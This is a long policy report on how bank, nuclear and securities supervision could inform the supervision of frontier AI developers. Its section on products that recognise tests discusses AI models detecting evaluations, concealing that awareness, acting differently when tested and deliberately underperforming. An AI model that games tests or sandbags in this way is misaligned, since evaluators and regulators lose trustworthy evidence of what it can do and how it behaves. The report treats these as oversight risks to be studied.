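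This duty is weak because the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the new guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

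Despite the exclusion, examiners have been asking banks what data their AI tools can reach, how the banks oversee outside suppliers, and who has the authority to switch a system off, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

### When the product recognises the test

Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test because the test was so unlike ordinary driving. In the laboratory, a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while the steering wheel stays almost still. The software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

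The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads, hoping to show Europe how clean they could be. Using portable equipment in the cars, the researchers found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. After they published this in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software repair. In September 2015, when American regulators would not certify its 2016 models, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States, and the affair cost it more than €30 billion, including fines and buybacks.

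Researchers have measured how well AI models recognise tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, meaning that, given one record of each type, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. For records of agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 0.95. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer material. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors.

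Those scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they notice one unprompted. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11%. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of test recognition inside its models in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, against less than 1% of real conversations.

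Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, the model took more covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the written reasoning of other models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

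Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cheating, but an AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heavier fines for fraud would therefore not solve the problem.

A version of the road test might help more. Evaluators could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model behaves deceptively in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If the rate in real use is 20 percentage points higher, at 25%, the model fails. Running more tests of the same kind would never reveal this. Evaluators would need records of real use, which the developer controls and which contain customers' private information. They also could not make the comparison for some dangerous situations, which exist only as tests.

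A regulator can still learn a lot from a test that the model recognises. If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, it can break into such computers. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. Failure at a dangerous task is also much weaker evidence that the model can't do it, since it might deliberately do badly.

### What AI can support now

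Regulators could already prescribe some designs for the computer systems around an AI model, such as controls on who can copy it. They cannot do the same for the model itself, because nobody knows a training method that reliably makes a highly capable model safe.

Regulators could use performance tests for particular abilities, but making them objective is harder than it was for stability control. Li and colleagues found that questions that revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could give results close to guessing with another. A regulator that used the same questions for every model might therefore conclude that a model lacked an ability when the questions had failed to reveal it.

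A numerical risk target is the least practical choice at present. Many nuclear plants have similar diesel generators, so analysts can estimate how often one fails. AI developers have no comparable record of failures. Much of the danger from AI also comes from deliberate misuse, which resembles the sabotage that nuclear studies usually leave out. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, so the safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking it.

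Developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, set a "High" threshold for computer security at the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model that reached this threshold needed safeguards before release, and one that reached the "Critical" threshold also needed them during development. Applying these thresholds requires evidence of what a model can do, which is easier to get than an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

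It can still be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the company made the decision itself. OpenAI likewise chose its own thresholds and judged the results. Its framework also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. A public regulator would have to take over at least some of those decisions.

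A safety case, the structured argument that Belfield wants developers to submit, requires more of them. For example, a company might claim that releasing a model will not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model fails at essential steps, or that the model could help but its safeguards would prevent this. The first argument does not hold if the model deliberately did badly in the tests, and the second needs evidence that determined people could not get round the safeguards. An independent reviewer can challenge each part of the argument, much as a bank's own experts are supposed to challenge its models.

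Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. A regulator that requires safety cases needs staff who can find the weak step in an argument, and the power to reject a safety case that has one.

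One view is that regulators can't set fixed rules without an agreed measure of risk. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that AI changes too quickly for any fixed framework and that fully validating it before use is nearly impossible. A rule based on the wrong measure could also make things worse. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, gives an example in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. Before the 2008 crisis, regulators and investors treated everything with a AAA credit rating as similarly safe, which hid the danger in complicated mortgage securities.

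The other view is that supervision should be flexible because of this same ignorance. Hsu wants supervisors to look at results more than procedures, and to revise their approach often. Bank examiners already seem to be doing something similar. The Daily Record reports that they are likely to rely on broad principles for now because formal guidance could soon be out of date. Even the American Banker article says banks remain responsible for managing the risks of AI.

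The case for flexibility is stronger, but it leaves room for some fixed rules. The government relied on prescribed accidents and large safety margins to license reactors for about two decades before it had a comprehensive risk study. Those rules missed some important dangers but were still worth having. AI regulators could likewise set fixed rules for duties that don't require a measure of overall risk, such as protecting models from theft, testing for listed dangers and reporting serious incidents. They could update the tests and thresholds as the technology changes. The general duty to manage risk would have to be enforceable, unlike the guidance on banks' models, or a developer under commercial pressure could ignore it.

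## Placing supervisors inside the firm

NHTSA can learn a good deal about a carmaker by buying one of its cars. Much of what matters at a nuclear plant or a bank is visible only from inside, so the NRC and the bank agencies station their own staff there. This gives officials far better information than written reports alone, but they do not always act on it. Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and Silicon Valley Bank both got into serious trouble with supervisors already in place.

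### Resident inspectors

Since the late 1970s the NRC has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. They are federal employees with offices at the plant. The operator must give them the same access as its own employees, who may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators about anything unusual. After the plant's morning meeting, the inspector reads the latest entries in the company's list of faults, then walks around the plant to check that the condition of equipment matches the records. Specialists from the NRC's regional office visit for deeper inspections of subjects such as fire protection.

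Resident inspectors cannot shut down a reactor on their own authority. They pass their findings to the regional office, and the NRC grades each one by its importance to safety, from green through white and yellow to red. Worse grades bring more inspections, which the operator pays for by the hour, on top of an annual fee that has recently exceeded $5 million per reactor. If the operator still does not fix the problem, senior officials can order changes or a shutdown.

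### Bank examiners

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who sat on the Federal Reserve's board from 2009 to 2017, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) why banks need supervisors as well as rules. An environmental regulator can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Regulators instead set requirements for substitutes, such as the amount of capital a bank has, and a bank can meet them while its risk grows.

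An early set of international rules, for example, required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. Many banks therefore made promises that expired just before the year was up. Regulators later closed this gap, but Tarullo mentions talk that some banks now give customers informal assurances instead. These assurances do not appear in the banks' formal reports, so only someone inside the bank is likely to discover them.

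In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American banking groups. These teams read daily, weekly and quarterly reports, meet everyone from business specialists to directors, and can ask for almost any internal document. They also examine particular subjects in depth. Each examination takes up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to Michael Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre.

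Examiners usually rate a bank once a year on six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash, and sensitivity to market prices. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and require it to seek approval for new directors or senior managers.

If examiners find a problem, they normally send a written notice called a "matter requiring attention", which has no immediate legal effect. The bank responds with a plan, and the examiners later check whether it has worked. If it has not, the agency can lower the bank's rating, negotiate a confidential agreement or issue a binding cease-and-desist order. It can also fine the bank or remove its managers. Banks tend to respond fastest when they want the agency's permission for a merger.

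The OCC gets its money mainly from fees on the banks it supervises, and the FDIC from deposit insurance premiums. The Federal Reserve uses its own earnings and charges the largest banking groups for their supervision. None of the three depends on Congress for an annual budget.

### Evidence on bank supervision

Examiners spend the most time on banks that already look risky, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks could make supervision look harmful. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law causes similar firms to receive different treatment.

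The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in their own district, even when a bank of the same size would not stand out in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) confirmed this with records of supervisors' working hours, then compared banks among the five largest in their district with similar banks that ranked lower in theirs. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and less volatile earnings, and were less affected by downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

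This finding is encouraging because it suggests that more supervision can reduce risk at little cost to the bank. But all these banks had supervisors, so the study measures the effect of additional supervision and cannot show what would happen without any. Being a district's leading bank might also make managers more cautious for reasons unrelated to supervision.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happened when savings banks lost much of their supervision. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it. The office then examined savings banks less often. The savings banks under its supervision took more risk and grew faster than those in other districts, and more of them failed.

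This is stronger evidence that supervisors restrain risk, because the savings banks had not caused the move. But the conditions were extreme. Congress had recently loosened the rules for savings banks, and many were close to insolvency, so their owners had little left to lose by gambling with insured deposits. The region's oil and property slump also makes it harder to measure how many failures the move caused. An AI developer has different reasons to take risks, and the study cannot show how strongly it would react to losing its supervisors.

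Agarwal and colleagues (2014) compared how federal and state examiners treated the same banks. They could do this because the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and banks reported worse loans and more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

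The comparison shows that two sets of officials can apply the same rules very differently, but not which set is right about a particular bank, since federal examiners could be too harsh. Still, the higher failure rates suggest that at least some of the state examiners' leniency was a mistake.

Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises two newer studies. One found that supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail, and that early action reduces the deposit insurer's losses but also reduces lending. The other found that examiners' ratings mostly reflect public data but add some private information, especially when examiners work on site or nearby. Supervision therefore seems to work on average. But an AI regulator would care most about rare disasters, and average effects on ordinary banks provide little evidence about those.

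### Davis-Besse

The water that cools the core at Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel when it leaks and dries. By the late 1990s, water was leaking through cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. During refuelling in 2000, workers found rust-coloured deposits on the lid and did not remove them all. Rust from the corrosion also clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which workers were changing as often as every other day by late 2001.

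NRC inspectors knew about several of these problems, but each had an innocent explanation and nobody connected them. The agency's inspector general reported that inspectors on site had learned of the deposits in 2000 without recognising what they meant. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the NRC had also inspected Davis-Besse less closely than it might have because it considered the plant a good performer.

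In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube, the NRC asked operators to show that their reactors were safe. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling, in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February.

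In early March workers found that acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep through the steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before closing the plant, although the operator was supposed to show that it was safe. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its past inspections. It later paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine and paid $28 million to settle a criminal case, and the reactor stayed shut for two years.

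More inspectors might have noticed the corrosion earlier, but they would not have changed the decision at headquarters. An evaluator inside an AI company could face both problems. Evidence of danger may be scattered among minor faults in the company's records, and the people who can stop a release will know exactly what a delay would cost.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had quadrupled in size within a few years by taking deposits from technology companies. Tarullo notes that about 94% of those deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. The bank had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year it reported capital of $15 billion, but the figure would have been minus $3 billion with the bonds valued at market prices.

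The rules let the bank ignore most of those losses as long as it did not sell the bonds, so its capital looked adequate. Supervisors should have been able to look beyond the reported capital, but they concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash needs instead of on how much cash it could raise. The government-backed bonds also seem to have reassured them.

The supervisors did find many problems. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. When its models gave unfavourable results, it changed their assumptions and carried on as before. In August 2022 supervisors rated its governance deficient and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it seven months later.

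On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

The supervisors had missed some of the danger and failed to act on some of what they knew. Tarullo notes that the public record does not show whether junior examiners raised concerns that their superiors overruled. He also warns that reviews of failed banks omit cases where supervisors prevented a failure. But he observes that three of the country's 25 largest banks failed within weeks of one another, which suggests that supervision could not reliably deal with serious weaknesses at banks that complied with the rules.

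### Why supervisors hold back

The usual explanation is regulatory capture. An examiner may go easy on a bank in the hope of getting a better-paid job there, or may come to see the business the way the bankers in the same building do.

The evidence that bank examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them is weak. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) followed the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the industry when enforcement was strict. They argue that banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when the rules are tough. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that job prospects explained the leniency of state examiners. Other agencies may be different, since Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

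Daily contact seems a more serious problem. Hsu recalls that before the 2008 crisis each bank had its own largely independent team of supervisors, and many teams believed their bank was above average. Agencies responded with committees and standard procedures, which made supervision more consistent but slower.

Tarullo thinks the greater danger now comes from examiners' career incentives within their own agency. Senior officials draw up a list of priorities, and an examiner who works through it is safe from criticism. An examiner who pursues an unlisted danger may run out of time for the list, or superiors may reject the concern, which also weakens the examiner's standing with the bank. The bank will probably not fail soon even if the examiner ignores the danger. The same incentives can lead examiners to fuss over minor items on the list and miss a major danger that is not on it.

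Political pressure also pushes supervisors toward leniency. In 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Banks notice excessive supervision and complain about it immediately, but the public usually learns of weak supervision only after a bank has failed.

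Supervisors have developed several remedies, each with a cost:

- **Rotation.** The OCC limits a chief examiner to five years at one bank. This brings in someone with fresh eyes but loses some of the predecessor's knowledge.
- **Waiting periods.** Senior examiners must generally wait a year before working for a bank they have recently supervised. A longer wait would deter more conflicts of interest, and probably more good applicants.
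- **Fees.** Compulsory fees protect an agency from budget cuts, but they can make it dependent on a large firm that is free to choose another regulator. Washington Mutual provided at least 12% of the income of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, before it failed in 2008.
- **Second reviews.** Another team can check an examiner's conclusions or compare the same practice at several banks. This catches local blind spots, but each extra approval can delay action.

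Tarullo would add an AI system that looks for unusual patterns, and supervisors would have to record what they did about each warning. A simpler Federal Reserve model had already indicated a possible cash problem at Silicon Valley Bank, but no one followed up. Requiring supervisors to record their responses may therefore be more useful than the AI.

Since 2025, US banking agencies have been narrowing supervision. The Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30% and restricted reviews that compare several banks. The FDIC and the OCC proposed to define unsafe practices mainly as those likely to cause material financial harm. PwC's *Regulator testimony, prediction markets and resolution reform* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, said at a hearing in June 2026 that the Federal Reserve had closed or downgraded some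 outstanding findings.

The Federal Reserve's focus on financial risk makes some sense, since supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had spent too much effort on procedures. But the Federal Reserve now also allows a large bank to count as "well managed" despite deficient governance, provided its capital and access to cash are satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank would probably have qualified in August 2022. Tarullo calls the narrow focus on financial risk badly misguided and doubts that supervision in its present form is reliable, even under leaders who want it to be strict.

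### Supervisors for AI developers

Peter Wills argues in detail for the banking approach in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He would give officials access to a developer's internal information and the power to prohibit, delay, modify or undo a model's deployment. The strongest reason for such access is that a developer may use an unreleased model internally, for example to help build the next one, long before any release test.

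Supervisors would mainly need whatever the company's own safety staff rely on, such as test results, records of a model's reasoning, and versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They would have less need for the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed something similar in the Financial Times in September 2026. A new federal office would place a team of technically skilled supervisors in each leading developer, starting early in a model's design. They would run stress tests in which the company's staff had to override or shut down a system, such as one that had taken control of an electricity grid. The company would not see the scenario beforehand. Chief supervisors would move to another company after three years, because AI changes faster than banking.

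Two professors at the Wharton School also want bank-style supervision. They suggest that industry fees fund it, and that its leaders be confirmed by the Senate but dismissible by the president. The expert staff would be protected from daily political pressure. That protection might not achieve much because, as bank supervision shows, an agency's leaders can leave the staff in place and demand more evidence before approving any action. Congress is unlikely to be able to protect the leaders from dismissal after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

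The blog post *Experts Everywhere*, which attacks the Wharton plan, raises the more practical objection that government employees might leak a developer's secrets or lose them to Chinese spies. The risk is real, but supervisors could reduce it by studying sensitive models only on the company's premises and never taking copies away.

#### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have badges, laptops, standing access to the company and permission to see nearly everything. Clubic has since reported that six independent evaluators have moved into Anthropic's offices. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised to match the commitment at OpenAI.

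These evaluators may see as much as bank examiners do, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can issue binding orders. Amodei seems to recognise the difference. He has asked governments to make the arrangement official, and in June he called for compulsory outside audits and government power to block dangerous systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026).

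In the meantime, companies could at least make their promises harder to abandon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends agreements that combine several years of company funding with guaranteed access, including access to models still in internal use. A company then couldn't quietly withdraw either the funding or the access while claiming credit for the other.

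#### Auditors for hire

Lawmakers have mostly preferred private auditors to public supervisors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire federally approved evaluators for ongoing safety reviews. The Illinois audit requirement, SB 315, also has developers hire their own auditors.

A California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certification would have given a developer some protection in court. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state, which would publish information about them and collect complaints.

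Hughes objects that a developer that hires its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before 2008, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. Requiring evaluators to be officially approved would exclude the worst ones, but the approved ones would still compete for customers. A regulator could remove much of the conflict by assigning an evaluator to each developer and billing the developer.

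| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | What they may see | What they may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Operators, through fees | The NRC | The plant, its records and its staff | Nothing alone; the NRC can order a shutdown |
| Bank examiners | Mostly banks, through fees and premiums | The bank agencies | Nearly all internal information | Nothing alone; their agency can order changes |
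| Wills's supervisors | A public agency, however funded | The agency | Extensive internal information | A deployment, before or after it starts |
| Hughes's supervisors | A public agency, however funded | The agency | Models from early design, documents and staff | Unsafe practices, through binding corrections |
| Wharton professors' supervisors | Developers, through fees | The agency, under leaders confirmed by the Senate | Confidential information, as in banking | Depends on the powers Congress grants |
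| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | No law decides | Anthropic | Nearly everything, by its own promise | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act evaluators | The developer | The developer, from an approved group | What the safety reviews require | Nothing alone |
| Illinois SB 315 auditors | The developer | The developer | What the audit requires | Nothing alone |
| California SB 813 certifiers | Developers that volunteer | The developer, from authorised bodies | What certification requires | The certificate, but not a release |
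| California AB 1405 auditors | The audited company | The company, from registered auditors | What the audit requires | Nothing |

Public supervision on the banking model would need far more staff than the United States now has for it. Placing 20 supervisors at each of five developers would take 100 people, roughly the size of the technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute spends about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart gets $10 million. If each supervisor cost $400,000 a year, the five teams would cost $40 million, or $8 million per developer, which is comparable to what a reactor's owner pays the NRC and easily affordable for a company that spends $1 billion on research. Hiring supervisors would be harder than paying for them, since many of the British institute's staff took a pay cut to join.

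Supervisors also need powers they can use for ordinary problems. The FDIC could originally do little about an unsafe bank except end its deposit insurance, which might destroy the bank. Bank regulators did not get cease-and-desist powers until 1966, and Congress added fines in 1978. A regulator that could only block an AI model would have much the same problem, because it would hesitate to do so over a badly kept log or a weak internal test. An AI regulator should also be able to demand a written answer within days, require a repair by a set date, or restrict one use of a model while the rest of the business continues.

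## Letting the industry police itself under a public regulator

Many of the people best able to judge an AI developer's work already work for one. Nuclear operators and stockbrokers each dealt with a similar shortage of independent experts by paying for a private body that inspects its own members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mainly on embarrassing its members and cannot close a plant, while the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can put a brokerage out of business. Both have the backing of a federal agency, which most similar bodies for AI so far lack.

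### Inspection by other companies' engineers

The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other utilities visits each plant for around two weeks. They watch people work and compare the plant with the best in the industry, whereas NRC inspectors mainly check whether the plant meets the rules. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that some 13,000 experts had taken part. The experts also take good ideas back to their own plants.

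INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the rating, but other chief executives do. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed them the results for every plant by name, and the head of a badly run utility had to sit through this among people whose opinion mattered. A poor rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company through which operators insure their own plants against damage, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. (A separate pool pays for harm to outsiders.)

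Secrecy encourages workers to speak openly and lets INPO criticise a plant without supplying evidence for a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public for similar reasons. But people who live near a plant cannot find out whether the industry's own experts consider it one of the worst.

INPO also stays out of lobbying. Jim Ellis, then its president, told World Nuclear News that it legally cannot advocate for nuclear power. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted oil companies to create an independent safety institute like INPO, and its *Safety is not proprietary* (2011) stressed the need for commitment from chief executives and boards. The companies instead set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group.

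### Peach Bottom

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is the best-known study of INPO. The title refers to why utilities accepted such intrusion: after Three Mile Island, each could lose its business because of an accident at another company's plant. Rees conducted well over 100 interviews and considers INPO a powerful force for change. Interviews are a good way to learn how executives pressure one another, but people inside an industry may overrate their own reforms.

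Embarrassment was not enough to improve performance at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, an INPO study concluded in December 1985 that the company's performance was still declining. The group's chronology lists 431 shortfalls at the plant, 141 of them in staff performance. The group also records that INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the company's head that nothing would improve until he personally acknowledged the need for real change.

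On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down, after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games in the control room. Pate then called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. By mid-1988 the company's chairman and president had both left. The first reactor did not restart until 1989.

INPO had identified the cause of the trouble more than a year before the shutdown, but it could not make the managers act. The NRC had that power, and INPO's criticism probably made it harder for those managers to stay.

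### How much credit INPO deserves

In 1980 American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they would have produced by running at full power all year. This share rose to 88% in 2000 and has since exceeded 90%. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which usually mean something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s.

These are large improvements, but nobody can say how much of them INPO caused. All the operators joined at once, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms in the same years and put its own inspectors on site. Operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the industry average. From the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping their reactors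 running.

Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. Davis-Besse was producing plenty of electricity while acid ate through its reactor lid, and neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's found the corrosion.

### FINRA

FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees stockbrokers, not banks. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as writing and enforcing rules, licensing brokers, watching the markets for manipulation and settling disputes. Its members' fees pay for most of this. The SEC must approve most of its rules, and public members outnumber industry members on its board.

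Nearly every firm that trades securities with the public must belong to FINRA. Until Congress ended the option in 1983, brokers could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining FINRA's predecessor. Expulsion therefore usually ends a firm's brokerage business, though the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use its fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body that wanted to block a dangerous model overnight could face the same objection, so it would need a public agency that can review such a decision within hours.

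*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. If proper compliance cost $20 million a year, a firm that neglected it and paid a $5 million fine every other year would save an average of $17.5 million a year. FINRA could threaten to expel the firm, but nobody would expect it to expel one the size of JPMorgan Chase over a record-keeping failure.

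FINRA has also been slow to use milder powers. In the first year it could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it worked from public records that anyone can check.

An industry body can also miss misconduct that falls outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA said it had no authority over. The SEC had authority over both businesses and also missed the fraud. An AI industry body that reviewed models only before public release would similarly leave out models that companies were using internally.

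### When self-policing works

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that groups of companies had been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power. For example, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to study the causes of crashes. The team aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American airline flight by 80% within ten years and, by its own calculation, slightly exceeded that target.

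Both industries had a shared reputation to protect. Passengers who hear about a crash may avoid flying altogether, whichever airline was involved. Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect after the leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, but their response was much weaker. The American industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, with no outside inspections and no real penalties. King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly, if anything. Companies with poor records had good reason to join, since membership improved their image and required little of them.

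A self-regulatory body therefore needs a way to make firms join and then improve. FINRA relies on the law, while INPO relies on the insurer, which requires membership, and on the prospect that the NRC will scrutinize uncooperative companies more closely.

Some critics doubt that the NRC was much of a threat. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collects examples of the agency giving in to the industry and takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987. The agency did sometimes rely too heavily on INPO. Congress had told it to set requirements for training nuclear workers, but instead of writing binding rules it relied on a training programme that INPO accredited. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that this was not enough. In 1993 the agency issued a rule that still left much of the work to INPO but gave the NRC something to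 enforce, which seems the right way to divide the job.

The remaining requirement is expert staff. INPO could borrow them from utilities because most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one developer would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

### Proposals for an AI body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, whose models anyone can download and modify. Any model that reached the body's thresholds on a group of tests would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from.

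Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, which, read literally, would let them submit a model the day before. Once the reviews had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass one before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

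The proposal attracted unusually wide support, including from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and from David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year. A few days after he published the proposal, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. The plan did not settle what the body would test, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to oversee a private regulator, but its expertise is in securities. Congress would almost certainly have to act before the body could bind AI developers.

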